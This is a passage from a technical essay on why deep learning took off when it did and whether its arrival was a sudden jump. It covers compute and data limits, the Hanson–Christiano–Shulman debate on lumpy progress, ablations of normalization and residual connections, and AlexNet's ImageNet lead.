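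Hinton himself gave an earlier version in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 course lecture. He said that computers had been thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, and the networks themselves too small. He also said that gradients vanished because the initial weights were too small. The two versions differ by a factor of about ten on data and a thousand on speed, so the figures are rough impressions. His point about the weights also conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe the fix as *smaller* starting weights. Starting weights can be too large or too small, but the usual rule of the 2000s made them too small.

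In his Turing Award lecture, Hinton called the increase in compute "the deciding factor". He said that three technical advances, pretraining, ReLU and dropout (switching off random units during training), had helped, but that much of the credit belonged to the people who built large datasets and fast computers. He had worked on all three advances and had reason to rate them highly, which makes his judgment more credible. However, he offered no measurement of how much each cause contributed.

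If compute was the main obstacle, people who followed hardware prices should have been able to predict the recovery. A 1995 bet that Hinton describes in *The ups and downs of back propagation* suggests they could not. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that they would not, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton said both men were wrong and the obstacle had been practical. Vapnik expected these networks to disappear even though computers had been getting cheaper for decades by 1995.

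### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the broadest case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He reasons that the available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so adding expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve results. Over a somewhat longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and simple methods that can use it overtake the hand-built ones.

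His examples come from several fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course about 20 years later and added learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

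These cases support Sutton's claim about human knowledge, but they leave open whether the fixes of 2006 to 2015 were necessary. Good initial weights, normalization and residual connections are general methods that help a network use more compute, the kind he favours, and they encode nothing about chess, speech or photographs. He acknowledges the need for such methods in passing when he writes that cheap computing power produced results once researchers had also found a way to use it well. Someone can accept his whole argument and still believe that the field lost years because it lacked them.

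Even the digit network of 2010 relied partly on knowledge its designers supplied. Cireşan and colleagues distorted the digit images to produce more training data. They designed some of the distortions to imitate the uncontrolled movements of hand muscles, and rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that experiment, titled a section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" According to an account of backpropagation's origins on Serious Science, computers in the 1980s were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those available when researchers invented the method in the 1960s and 1970s. Slow hardware may be another reason for the delay in adopting backpropagation that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize, since the method could not have done much that was useful on the machines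 of 1967.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun's team had published in 1989. The network closely resembled the postcode reader described earlier. It had 9,760 adjustable parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy substituted MNIST digits, shrunk to the same 16 by 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a Sun workstation, while Karpathy's took about 90 seconds on his laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast.

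He then added modern methods one after another without changing the network's size. The table gives the number of mistakes on 2,007 test images.

| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 87 |
| Also AdamW, a descendant of RMSprop | 72 |
| Also randomly shifted training images, with more passes | 43 |
| Also dropout and ReLU, with more passes | 32 |
| Rebuilt 1989 network with 50,000 training images and more passes | 54 |
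| All the modern methods with 50,000 training images | 24 |

Better methods removed about 60 percent of the mistakes, and seven times as much data removed about a third. Karpathy estimates that the improved network would have needed almost 12 days of training on the original workstation. LeCun's team could have waited that long, so in this case there was some compute overhang, meaning their computer could have produced a much better digit reader than it did.

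But little of the gain came from making the network trainable. The rebuilt version already misclassified only 0.6 percent of its training images, and the biggest improvements came with shifted images and dropout, both of which reduce overfitting. Replacing tanh with ReLU in the original network gave no substantial gain. Karpathy noted that normalization and residual connections become relevant only in much larger networks. He then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that further progress would have required a larger network and therefore a faster computer.

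A loose comparison suggests that knowing the methods of 2022 would have put a digit-reading laboratory in 1989 less than nine years ahead. By 1998, LeCun's group had a convolutional network with an error of 0.95 percent on MNIST, compared with 1.59 percent for the 1989 network improved with those methods. The comparison is loose because the 1998 network had larger images and eight times as many of them to learn from. On harder tasks, such as recognizing photographs, neither the data nor the computers of 1989 would have allowed a similar test.

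### Hanson on lumpy innovation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects smooth progress for reasons that have little to do with hardware. He asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of the total arrives in a few large steps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he explains why this matters for forecasts. If human-level AI is 200 years away on average and will arrive in a single step that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is about half a percent every year, including next year. If it will instead arrive through thousands of small steps, people will see it coming.

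Hanson's most concrete evidence comes from citations. He argues that if machine learning advanced in unusually large steps, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution of the resulting scores is nearly the same in most fields. The most cited papers account for only a modest share of the total, so progress measured this way is not very lumpy.

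The uniformity that Hanson relies on may be a weakness of the measure. A measure that is nearly the same in every field is poor evidence about whether one field is an exception. Perhaps the top paper in any field collects about the same share of citations whether it describes a revolution or a modest improvement. Citations would then measure a paper's rank among its rivals rather than the size of the advance. Hanson thought this unlikely, because it would be a surprising coincidence for the distribution of ranks to hide large differences between fields. But in the interview he allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense".

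His evidence from technology avoids this problem because it measures performance directly. He recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps in speed or efficiency make up a small fraction of the total improvement. He says such patterns arise partly because a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads its benefits over time.

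The history of deep networks fits that explanation. Batch normalization needed a higher learning rate and several other changes to deliver its full speed-up. The 152-layer network of 2015 combined residual connections with normalization, ReLU, the corrected initial weights and graphics cards. But a small change in method can still produce a large improvement in results, as the factor of two in the initial weights did.

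Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the Go program, was a lump. He thinks it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing, and that one such event should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often they occur, just as one large earthquake should not. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate suggested. This counts against his estimate, but less against his view that progress comes in small steps, because many small steps can follow each other quickly.

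### Christiano on weaker versions

Paul Christiano argues that an AI system that could transform the economy would be enormously valuable, and that a slightly worse one would be nearly as valuable and easier to build. With many groups looking for profitable improvements, someone would probably build the slightly worse system first. The stronger one would then have to compete with its predecessors and would be only moderately better than them.

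Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky, used this reasoning to defend evidence from ships and bridges. She said bridges resemble AI only in that people try hard to improve both. For her, the useful question was how often people who put a lot of resources into a technology find an innovation that greatly improves on the existing baseline. AI Impacts tried to answer it with a survey of sudden jumps in past technologies. Cotra also applied Yudkowsky's example of the Wright Flyer to Christiano's view. On that view, an early version of the kind of AI that will matter already exists, and its effects were small at first, as the Flyer's were.

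Christiano did not consider the transformer a counterexample to his position, because he thought its measured advantage over earlier networks was too small. But he made his position easier to test by saying he would be surprised by a change that made a non-scaling algorithm scale. The fixes for deep networks come close to this description. For instance, corrected initial weights allowed a stalled 30-layer network to train, but that network was less accurate than a 14-layer one, so the fix gave nobody a sudden lead.

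He also expects progress to become smoother as a field grows, since more people are looking for each improvement. Neural network research in the 2000s was not very competitive in this sense. Hinton recalled that a leading machine learning conference turned down one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. Around 2009, a reviewer for a different conference told Yoshua Bengio that papers on neural networks had no place there. Under those conditions, a simple idea could easily go unnoticed for years. AI laboratories today employ far more people and test far more ideas, so fewer simple improvements may remain undiscovered than the long delays of that period suggest.

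Smooth progress in Christiano's sense can still be fast. In 2021 he put the chance of a fast takeoff, a very rapid transition to powerful AI, at about 30 percent. If such AI came within ten years, he expected the transition to take perhaps a year, and very likely more than two months.

### Shulman on coincidence

Carl Shulman, another researcher in that debate, based his argument on the number of people who contribute to a technology. Suppose progress is the sum of N independent advances with an average size of μ and a standard deviation of s. The total is then about Nμ, and its typical deviation from that figure, as a fraction of the total, is

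(s/μ) / √N

If s is three times μ, so that some advances are much larger than others, the total typically deviates from its expected value by 30 percent with 100 advances and by 3 percent with 10,000. Shulman thinks past technology, including computer science, has been regular enough for this averaging to work as a first approximation. The averaging would fail if a few advances outweighed all the rest.

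Shulman's default forecast is also fast. AI systems that help with AI research could make progress accelerate sharply, with a rapid increase in computing power near the end. Some people also expect a huge algorithmic leap, without weaker predecessors, at the same time. Shulman called this a "separate, additional miracle", because leaps of that size are very rare and this one would have to arrive just as the acceleration began. For example, if such leaps occurred every 50 years on average and the acceleration lasted two years, the chance of one happening in that period would be about 4 percent.

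This calculation treats the leap and the arrival of powerful AI as independent. Yudkowsky thinks a leap may itself produce powerful AI, in which case it would be no coincidence that the two arrive together. Shulman partly allowed for this when he said a given milestone is disproportionately likely to fall within an unusually large jump. If 95 of 100 advances have size 1 and the other five have size 10, the large ones are 5 percent of the advances but cover 50 of the 145 units of progress. A milestone at a random point then has about a 34 percent chance of falling inside a large advance, which is consistent with Shulman's view that most milestones fall elsewhere.

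Shulman saw little sign that a single missing idea accounts for most of the remaining distance to powerful AI, though the answer would change if one did. AI systems had overtaken people in one skill after another over several decades, and by 2021 they could do a good deal of mathematics and language with far less computing power than a human brain. He also thought human intelligence probably came more from larger brains, and from gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture, than from a fundamental change in how brains work.

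## Was any single fix indispensable?

If deep learning depended on one lucky discovery, deep networks should fail without it. Since 2010, researchers have removed each of the main fixes and looked for a substitute. They have found substitutes for layer-wise pretraining, normalization and residual connections, although these have often meant slower training or more mistakes on new data. Nobody has made deep networks work without some way of controlling the size of the signal as it passes through the layers.

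### A better optimizer in place of pretraining

Martens (2010) argued in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* that gradient descent struggles with deep networks because of the shape of the loss, which can resemble a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost level floor. Suppose the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 100 across the valley and 0.01 along it. Gradient descent becomes unstable across the valley if the learning rate exceeds 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, each step covers a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance along the floor, so getting halfway takes about 6,900 steps. Newton's method, a classical technique, divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction, and in this simple valley it reaches the lowest point in one step.

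The same division helps with vanishing gradients. When the gradients for the lower layers shrink, the curvature for those layers shrinks similarly, so dividing the gradient by the curvature gives steps of a sensible size.

Newton's method is normally far too expensive for a neural network, because it needs the Hessian, a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. One of Martens's networks had about 2.8 million weights, so its Hessian would have had 8 trillion entries. His method never writes the table out. It needs only the product of the Hessian H with a chosen direction d, which it can get from two gradients:

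Hd ≈ (∇f(θ + εd) − ∇f(θ)) / ε

where f is the loss, θ is the list of weights and ε is a small number. A standard procedure called conjugate gradient then combines many such products, sometimes hundreds, into one good step. Each step is costly, but training rarely took more than 200 of them. (In practice Martens used a close relative of the Hessian that gave better steps.)

Martens tested the method on deep autoencoders that Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov had used in 2006 to show the value of pretraining. Each network compressed an image into a narrow middle layer, with 30 units for handwritten digits and six for artificial curves, and then reconstructed it. The table gives the average squared error of the reconstructions.

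| Task | Pretraining, older optimizer | Random weights, Hessian-free | Pretraining, Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves, training | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Curves, test | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Digits, training | 2.07 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Digits, test | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.28 |

The new optimizer, starting from random weights, fitted the training data better than pretraining had. But when Martens combined the two, pretraining cut the test error on digits by about a tenth. This fits the idea that pretraining provided both a better starting point and some knowledge about the inputs, since an optimizer can replace only the better starting point.

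Three years later, a much simpler method came close to the same results. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, used momentum, which Boris Polyak had described in 1964. The optimizer keeps a running velocity v for each weight w:

v ← μv − εg
w ← w + v

Here g is the gradient, ε is the learning rate and μ is a number slightly below 1. If g stays the same, v builds up to 1/(1 − μ) times an ordinary step, which is 100 times for μ = 0.99. If g keeps changing sign, its contributions mostly cancel. Momentum therefore speeds up movement along the valley floor without much bouncing between the sides.

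On the digits, the training error was 2.1 with plain gradient descent, 0.73 with the best form of momentum and 0.69 with an improved Hessian-free method. On the curves, the errors were 0.48, 0.074 and 0.058, respectively. Even plain gradient descent did well with enough steps. Sutskever and his co-authors cite a 2011 experiment in which it beat the published results for pretraining, using Glorot and Bengio's starting weights and 1.7 million steps.

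Momentum could not make up for bad starting weights, however. When Sutskever and colleagues halved the size of their starting weights, the error rose from 0.074 to 16. Doubling the size raised it only to 0.083. Good starting weights and momentum were complements in this experiment, because momentum was of little use until the weights were large enough.

### Dynamical isometry

Several of the later substitutes aim to do more than the original rules for initial weights, which keep the average size of the signal steady. That average can stay steady even when individual signals grow or shrink a great deal. Suppose each layer multiplies a signal by either 1.4 or 0.2, with equal probability. The average squared factor is exactly 1, but a signal that meets each factor 25 times in 50 layers shrinks to 0.28²⁵ of its original size, or about one part in 70 trillion. The average stays at 1 only because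 a tiny fraction of signals grow enormously.

The Jacobian of a network describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a layered network, it is essentially the same long product of weights and slopes that carries the error signal back, taken in the forward direction. The Jacobian's singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals in different directions. A network has dynamical isometry if all of these values are close to 1. Small differences between inputs then keep roughly their original size as they pass forward through the network, and so do error signals as they pass backward. Glorot and Bengio had already suggested in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* that training might be harder when the singular values of each layer were far from 1.

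Independent random weights cannot achieve this in a deep network, even with the right variance. Orthogonal matrices can, because they only rotate or reflect a signal, so any product of them has singular values of exactly 1. The activation function's slopes must also be close to 1. Tanh meets this condition when signals are small, but ReLU cannot meet it in an ordinary layered network because inactive units have a slope of zero.

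### Ten thousand layers from initial weights alone

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to convolutional networks with tanh units, no normalization and no residual connections. They trained a 4,000-layer network on MNIST. With independent random weights of the correct variance, its accuracy was still below 60 percent after about 60 passes through the data. With orthogonal weights of the same variance, it passed 60 percent after one pass and reached 95 percent after about seven.

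Orthogonal weights alone did not ensure accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-10, networks with thousands of layers could classify all their training images correctly, but deeper networks did worse on test images. Xiao and his co-authors traced this to the convolutional filters, which combine neighbouring positions in an image. Over many layers, this averaging removes most of the spatial detail. They therefore put all of each filter's starting weight on its central position and set the rest to zero, so that the network initially processed each position separately. The filters could then learn to combine neighbouring positions during training.

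With this change, a 10,000-layer network reached 99 percent accuracy on MNIST and 82 percent on CIFAR-10, and the number of training passes needed did not grow with depth. The CIFAR-10 result was unimpressive partly because the network shrank the images early on to save computation. Without that step, a 50-layer version reached 89.9 percent, about as good as the best tanh network the researchers could find. A 110-layer residual network built by Kaiming He and colleagues had reached 93.6 percent three years earlier.

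More depth also stopped helping somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that normalization and residual connections probably make networks better as well as easier to train. Zhang, Botev and Martens noted in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) that plain networks of this kind also trained significantly more slowly than residual networks of the same depth.

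### Residual networks without normalization

A residual block computes x + F(x), so it is a perfect isometry when F(x) is zero. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) used this to replace normalization. It set the last layer of each F to zero at the start, rescaled the other starting weights, and added a few learned constants. Each block therefore starts by copying its input. It can still learn because the zeroed layer receives nonzero inputs, so that layer's weights change at the first training step.

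Fixup trained residual networks as stably as normalization did, even with 10,000 layers. With suitable regularization, it also matched the best results of the time in image classification and machine translation. It is therefore one of the most complete substitutes for normalization, though it keeps the residual connections. Other researchers later found that multiplying each residual branch F by a single learned number, starting at zero, had a similar effect.

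### Networks with neither device

Removing both normalization and residual connections from a deep ReLU network exposes a problem that He and colleagues' rule for initial weights does not address. The rule preserves the length of a signal but not the angle between two signals. If c is the cosine of the angle between the signals for two images, then in a wide ReLU layer with random weights the next layer's value is about

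c′ = c + (√(1 − c²) − c · arccos c) / π

Two unrelated images start with c = 0. After one layer c is 0.32, after two it is 0.49, and after 50 it is about 0.99. By then the upper layers receive almost the same input for every image, so gradient descent has little information for telling images apart.

Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, dealt with this by adjusting the activation function. Their method, deep kernel shaping, replaces f(z) with

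γ · (f(αz + β) + δ)

and computes the four constants from the depth and structure of the network before training starts. The constants keep lengths steady and limit how much the whole network distorts angles. They also stop the function from becoming almost a straight line, which would preserve angles perfectly but make learning very slow. The adjustment doesn't change which functions the network can represent, since different weights could have had the same effect.

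On ImageNet, a 101-layer network without skip connections or normalization layers trained as fast as a standard residual network, which Martens and his co-authors believed nobody had achieved before. This required both the adjusted activation function and K-FAC, a second-order optimizer. With ordinary gradient descent, the network trained more slowly than the standard one. Its accuracy on new images was a few percentage points below the standard network's. The method's theory does not cover attention layers, so the method does not directly apply to transformers.

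In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap with a leaky ReLU whose negative slope depends on the depth of the network. A leaky ReLU with slope a can be written as

f(z) = a · z + (1 − a) · max(0, z)

The first term copies the input, so the activation function contains a small shortcut. The researchers proved that, at the start of training, such a network changes the angles between signals exactly as a certain residual network would. This substitute for shortcut connections works partly by reproducing their effect.

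They also removed the two devices separately and together. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after 90 passes through the data. All the networks without normalization or shortcuts had carefully chosen starting weights.

| Network | 50 layers, gradient descent | 50 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, gradient descent | 101 layers, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts and batch normalization | 76.3% | 76.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
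| Shortcuts, adjusted leaky ReLU | 76.0% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| Batch normalization only | 72.6% | 72.8% | 43.4% | 67.6% |
| Neither | 63.7% | 72.6% | 41.6% | 71.8% |
| Neither, adjusted leaky ReLU | 71.0% | 74.6% | 70.0% | 74.2% |

How much a network needed shortcuts depended on its depth and optimizer. At 50 layers, batch normalization made up for most of the accuracy lost without them. At 101 layers with gradient descent, it hardly helped, and accuracy fell by more than 30 points. Changing either the optimizer or the activation function recovered most of that loss. With both changes and twice as much training, the 101-layer network without shortcuts reached 75.9 percent accuracy, compared with 77.6 percent for the standard network. In a talk at the University of Oxford, Martens attributed the success of residual networks more to the particular way their parts combine than to any single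 part.

A more recent method again relies only on the starting weights. Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025), in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, start from the fact that an ordinary ReLU network can't preserve signals in every direction. They ask it to preserve them only in some directions, which must be the same in every layer. Their layers compute

Qᵀ ReLU(Qx)

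with one random orthogonal matrix Q shared by the whole network at the start. The first layer rotates the input, sets the negative values to zero and rotates back. The second layer's Q undoes that last rotation, so it meets only values that are already zero or positive and passes them on unchanged. The network loses information once, whereas a network with a new random matrix in every layer would lose more each time.

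The tests used MNIST and networks with 64 units per layer and between 5 and 200 layers. Among the ordinary ReLU networks, only those with the shared matrix trained reliably at every depth. Residual networks with standard or independent orthogonal starting weights did not. They did when each block computed x − 2BᵀReLU(Bx), with B orthogonal, which flips the sign of some values but keeps all their sizes. The networks were small and the task was easy, but the results show that a shortcut is not always enough without suitable weights or normalization.

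### Why removing one fix at a time can mislead

An ablation will show almost no loss if other components can do the same job as the one removed, however important the job is.

Suppose a network faces one obstacle, and its error is 5 percent plus 80 percentage points times the fraction of the obstacle that remains. Each of three fixes removes 90 percent of whatever is left of the obstacle.

| Fixes in use | Obstacle remaining | Error |
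|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.001 | 5.08% |
| Two | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| One | 0.1 | 13% |
| None | 1 | 85% |

Removing any one of the three fixes raises the error by 0.72 points. The three ablations add up to about 2.2 points, but together the fixes lower the error by almost 80. The credit each fix gets also depends on the order of discovery. The first lowers the error by 72 points, the second by 7.2 and the third by 0.72, though each cuts the error by the same factor.

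The 50-layer networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with gradient descent follow this pattern. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points when they removed batch normalization and rescaled the blocks, and by 3.7 points when they removed the shortcuts. It fell by 12.6 points when they removed both normalization and the shortcuts, two and a half times the sum of the separate drops. Rescaling the blocks is a mild substitute for normalization, so the 1.3-point drop slightly understates the effect of removing normalization alone.

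Complements produce the opposite mistake. If two changes lower the error by 70 points together and do nothing separately, removing either one will raise the error by 70 points, and adding the two effects will give 140. Good starting weights and momentum come closer to this case. Single ablations can therefore overstate or understate what a group of fixes achieved, and the only way to find out which is to remove the fixes in combination.

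### What was available at the time

A substitute that exists today might not have been found without the original fix. Martens and colleagues based deep kernel shaping on a detailed analysis of why normalization, residual connections and ReLU work. They also had a standard residual network for comparison, so they knew that networks could be trained at that depth and speed. A network with neither normalization nor residual connections matched the training speed of residual networks on ImageNet six years after those first appeared. The search also took a lot of compute. Each experiment ran 36 training processes in parallel to find a good learning rate, and each process used 16 of Google's AI chips.

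The substitutes for pretraining depended less on hindsight. Mathematicians had studied Hessian-free optimization for decades, and momentum was almost 50 years old when Sutskever and his co-authors showed how much it could help. Interest in momentum had faded after the 1990s, they explain, because theory suggested it would not help in the final stage of training with noisy gradients. In deep networks the early stage matters more. But their experiments would have been hard to run much earlier. By the rule of six operations per connection, training the digit autoencoder took about 2.5 quadrillion operations, which would take roughly ten months on a computer that performs 100 million a second.

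Highway networks are better evidence that shortcuts did not depend on one group's luck, since a different laboratory introduced them a few months before residual networks appeared. But both groups could draw on earlier work, so the discoveries were not fully independent.

A long wait is less likely when any of several solutions would work. If researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a particular solution, they will need 20 years on average. If any one of six solutions would do, each with the same independent chance, the average wait falls to just under four years. The real chances were not independent, because a field that neglects deep networks will be slow to find any of the solutions. The long delay before 2006 is therefore better evidence of how many people were looking, and what computers they had, than of how hard it was to find one particular idea.

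## How large was the jump when deep networks arrived?

The 2012 ImageNet contest is a good place to look for a sudden jump because a deep network, AlexNet, competed with the best rival methods on the same photographs. From 2010 on, contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories and then tested them on new images. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was about 16 percent, and the runner-up's was 26 percent. By one estimate, this put AlexNet three to six years ahead of the previous trend, but that trend came from only two earlier contests.

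### What AlexNet combined

AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton measured the effect of several design choices separately in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted with new commentary in 2017).

| Design choice | Measured effect |
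|---|---|
| ReLU instead of tanh | 25% training error in a sixth of the passes (smaller network, CIFAR-10) |
| Full network on two cards, instead of about half on one | top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Rescaling each unit's output by its neighbours' | top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Overlapping windows when shrinking the image | top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
| Averaging the guesses for ten crops of each image | top-5 error 1.3 points lower |
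| Averaging five networks | top-5 error 1.8 points lower |

ReLU doesn't flatten out for large inputs as tanh does, but the only benefit shown here is faster training. If the same sixfold speedup held for AlexNet, a tanh version would have needed more than a month of training. At the rate of hardware progress that Cireşan and colleagues estimated, computers would take roughly three to four years to become six times faster. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

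Two other methods reduced overfitting. Dropout switched off half the units at random in two of the fully connected layers, which roughly doubled the number of training steps. Random crops and mirror images multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to each other. The researchers reported substantial overfitting when they left out either one, but gave no error rates for those cases. Without the crops, they would have had to use a much smaller network.

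Looking back in 2017, AlexNet's creators called the large labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". That dataset had also arrived abruptly. According to Understanding AI, Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton calculated that labelling the full ImageNet collection with student helpers would take more than 18 years. Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks cut this to two years. AlexNet's lead therefore reflects the combined effect of new data, graphics cards and better methods, and the ablations don't separate them.

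### Why its error has two values

A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2 percent. Averaging the predictions of five such networks reduced it to 16.4 percent. The team also trained two networks on the whole ImageNet collection, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then trained them further on the contest's 1,000 categories. Averaging all seven networks reduced the error to 15.3 percent.

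ImageNet's official results list both entries and describe the one with 16.4 percent error as "using only supplied training data", which makes it the fairer figure for comparing methods. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team, had an error of 26.2 percent with a weighted combination of classifiers that used hand-designed image features. Even a single AlexNet had an error eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

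Luck in the choice of test images cannot explain the gap. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, calculated 99.9 percent confidence intervals of 16.0 to 16.8 percent for AlexNet's error rate and 25.7 to 26.7 percent for the runner-up's.

### Three, four or six years of progress

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet 2.9 years ahead of the previous pace of progress. The winning error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points the following year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier pace.

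Measuring progress in percentage points of error assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. AI Impacts thinks that unlikely, since cutting the error from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. It therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error, which treats each halving as an equal step, and with 1 divided by the error, which gives even more weight to gains at low error rates.

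| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 1 / error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

With the 15.3 percent entry, the three answers would be 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years.

A trend based on two contests is fragile. AlexNet would have been 1.5 years ahead on the first scale if the 2011 winner had done one point better, and 6.4 years ahead if it had done one point worse. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The organizers also changed some of the categories each year until 2012, but this probably did not create the gap, which also appears on the 2010 test images. The best published error on those images had fallen from 28.2 to 25.7 percent by 2011, and a single AlexNet had an error of 17.0 percent.

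AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead on any of these scales, but that conclusion depends on treating 2011 as a typical year. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. If the runner-up represents what older methods could do by 2012, those methods had improved by only 2 points in two years. At 1 point a year, AlexNet's lead of 9.8 points equals almost ten years of progress, and on the logarithmic scale it equals almost 13. This estimate is reasonable, but not better than AI Impacts' estimate, because the 2012 categories may have been harder. The contest results show that AlexNet was far ahead of its rivals, but they aren't enough to determine whether it was three years ahead or thirteen.

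The later contests are better evidence of what kind of change this was. The table combines figures from Russakovsky and colleagues with later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning error | Reduction from previous winner listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
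| 2017 | 2.25% | 37% (two years) |

Both 2014 and 2015 brought larger proportional gains than AlexNet did, so AlexNet looks more like the start of a faster trend than a single step. A forecaster who accepted AlexNet's result but expected the old pace to resume would have predicted an error of about 12.6 percent for 2015, three and a half times the actual figure. Part of the acceleration came from extra effort. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority had switched to deep convolutional networks.

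The faster trend also had practical effects that the jump in any single year doesn't show. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people on the task and found a median error of 19 percent. A person who had studied the categories had an error of 5.1 percent. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat the untrained group, and residual networks beat the trained person three years later.

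### Speech recognition

Deep networks entered speech recognition more gradually. In 2009, researchers used layer-wise pretraining to train networks with up to eight hidden layers, and tested them on TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the results as "only slightly superior" to those of the best earlier system. Training was so slow, even on graphics cards, that the researchers could not test which parts of their method mattered.

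A larger gain came two years later on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra words as a share of the words spoken. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports a rate of 17.0 percent for a deep network, down from 23.6 percent for an older type of statistical model trained on the same 309 hours of speech.

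Switchboard has a much longer history than ImageNet. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists error rates of 43 percent in 1995, 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004, all before deep networks. The IBM system, which combined several neural networks, reached 8.0 percent in 2015. The error fell by an average of just under 6 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, and at almost exactly the same rate from 2004 to 2015.

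At that pace, the drop from 23.6 to 17.0 percent equals five or six years of progress. But 17.0 percent was worse than the 15.2 percent that IBM had achieved in 2004, so there was no jump over the best earlier result. This comparison is rough because the 2004 figure comes from a different evaluation, but the size of a jump clearly depends a lot on the system used for comparison. Deep networks were far better than a conventional system built from the same data, while the best conventional systems had received years of additional engineering. Saon and colleagues noted that deep networks let several laboratories easily reach 12 to 14 percent with much simpler systems.

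The steady average from 2004 to 2015 could also hide several years of stagnation followed by rapid catching up. AI Impacts' method doesn't count catching up as a jump, because it subtracts the years since the last record.

Pretraining became unnecessary here too once labelled data was plentiful. Deng and colleagues found that ReLU made training much faster, but in Saon and colleagues' experience, ReLU networks were no more accurate than sigmoid ones when trained on a few hundred hours of speech. Most of the networks in Saon and colleagues' 2015 system still used sigmoid units. Deng and colleagues gave much of the credit to faster hardware and to a change in the output layer that let the network distinguish many more variants of each speech sound.

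### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, to find out how often technologies make sudden leaps. It measured jumps the same way that AlexNet's was measured. The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years, and judged separately whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

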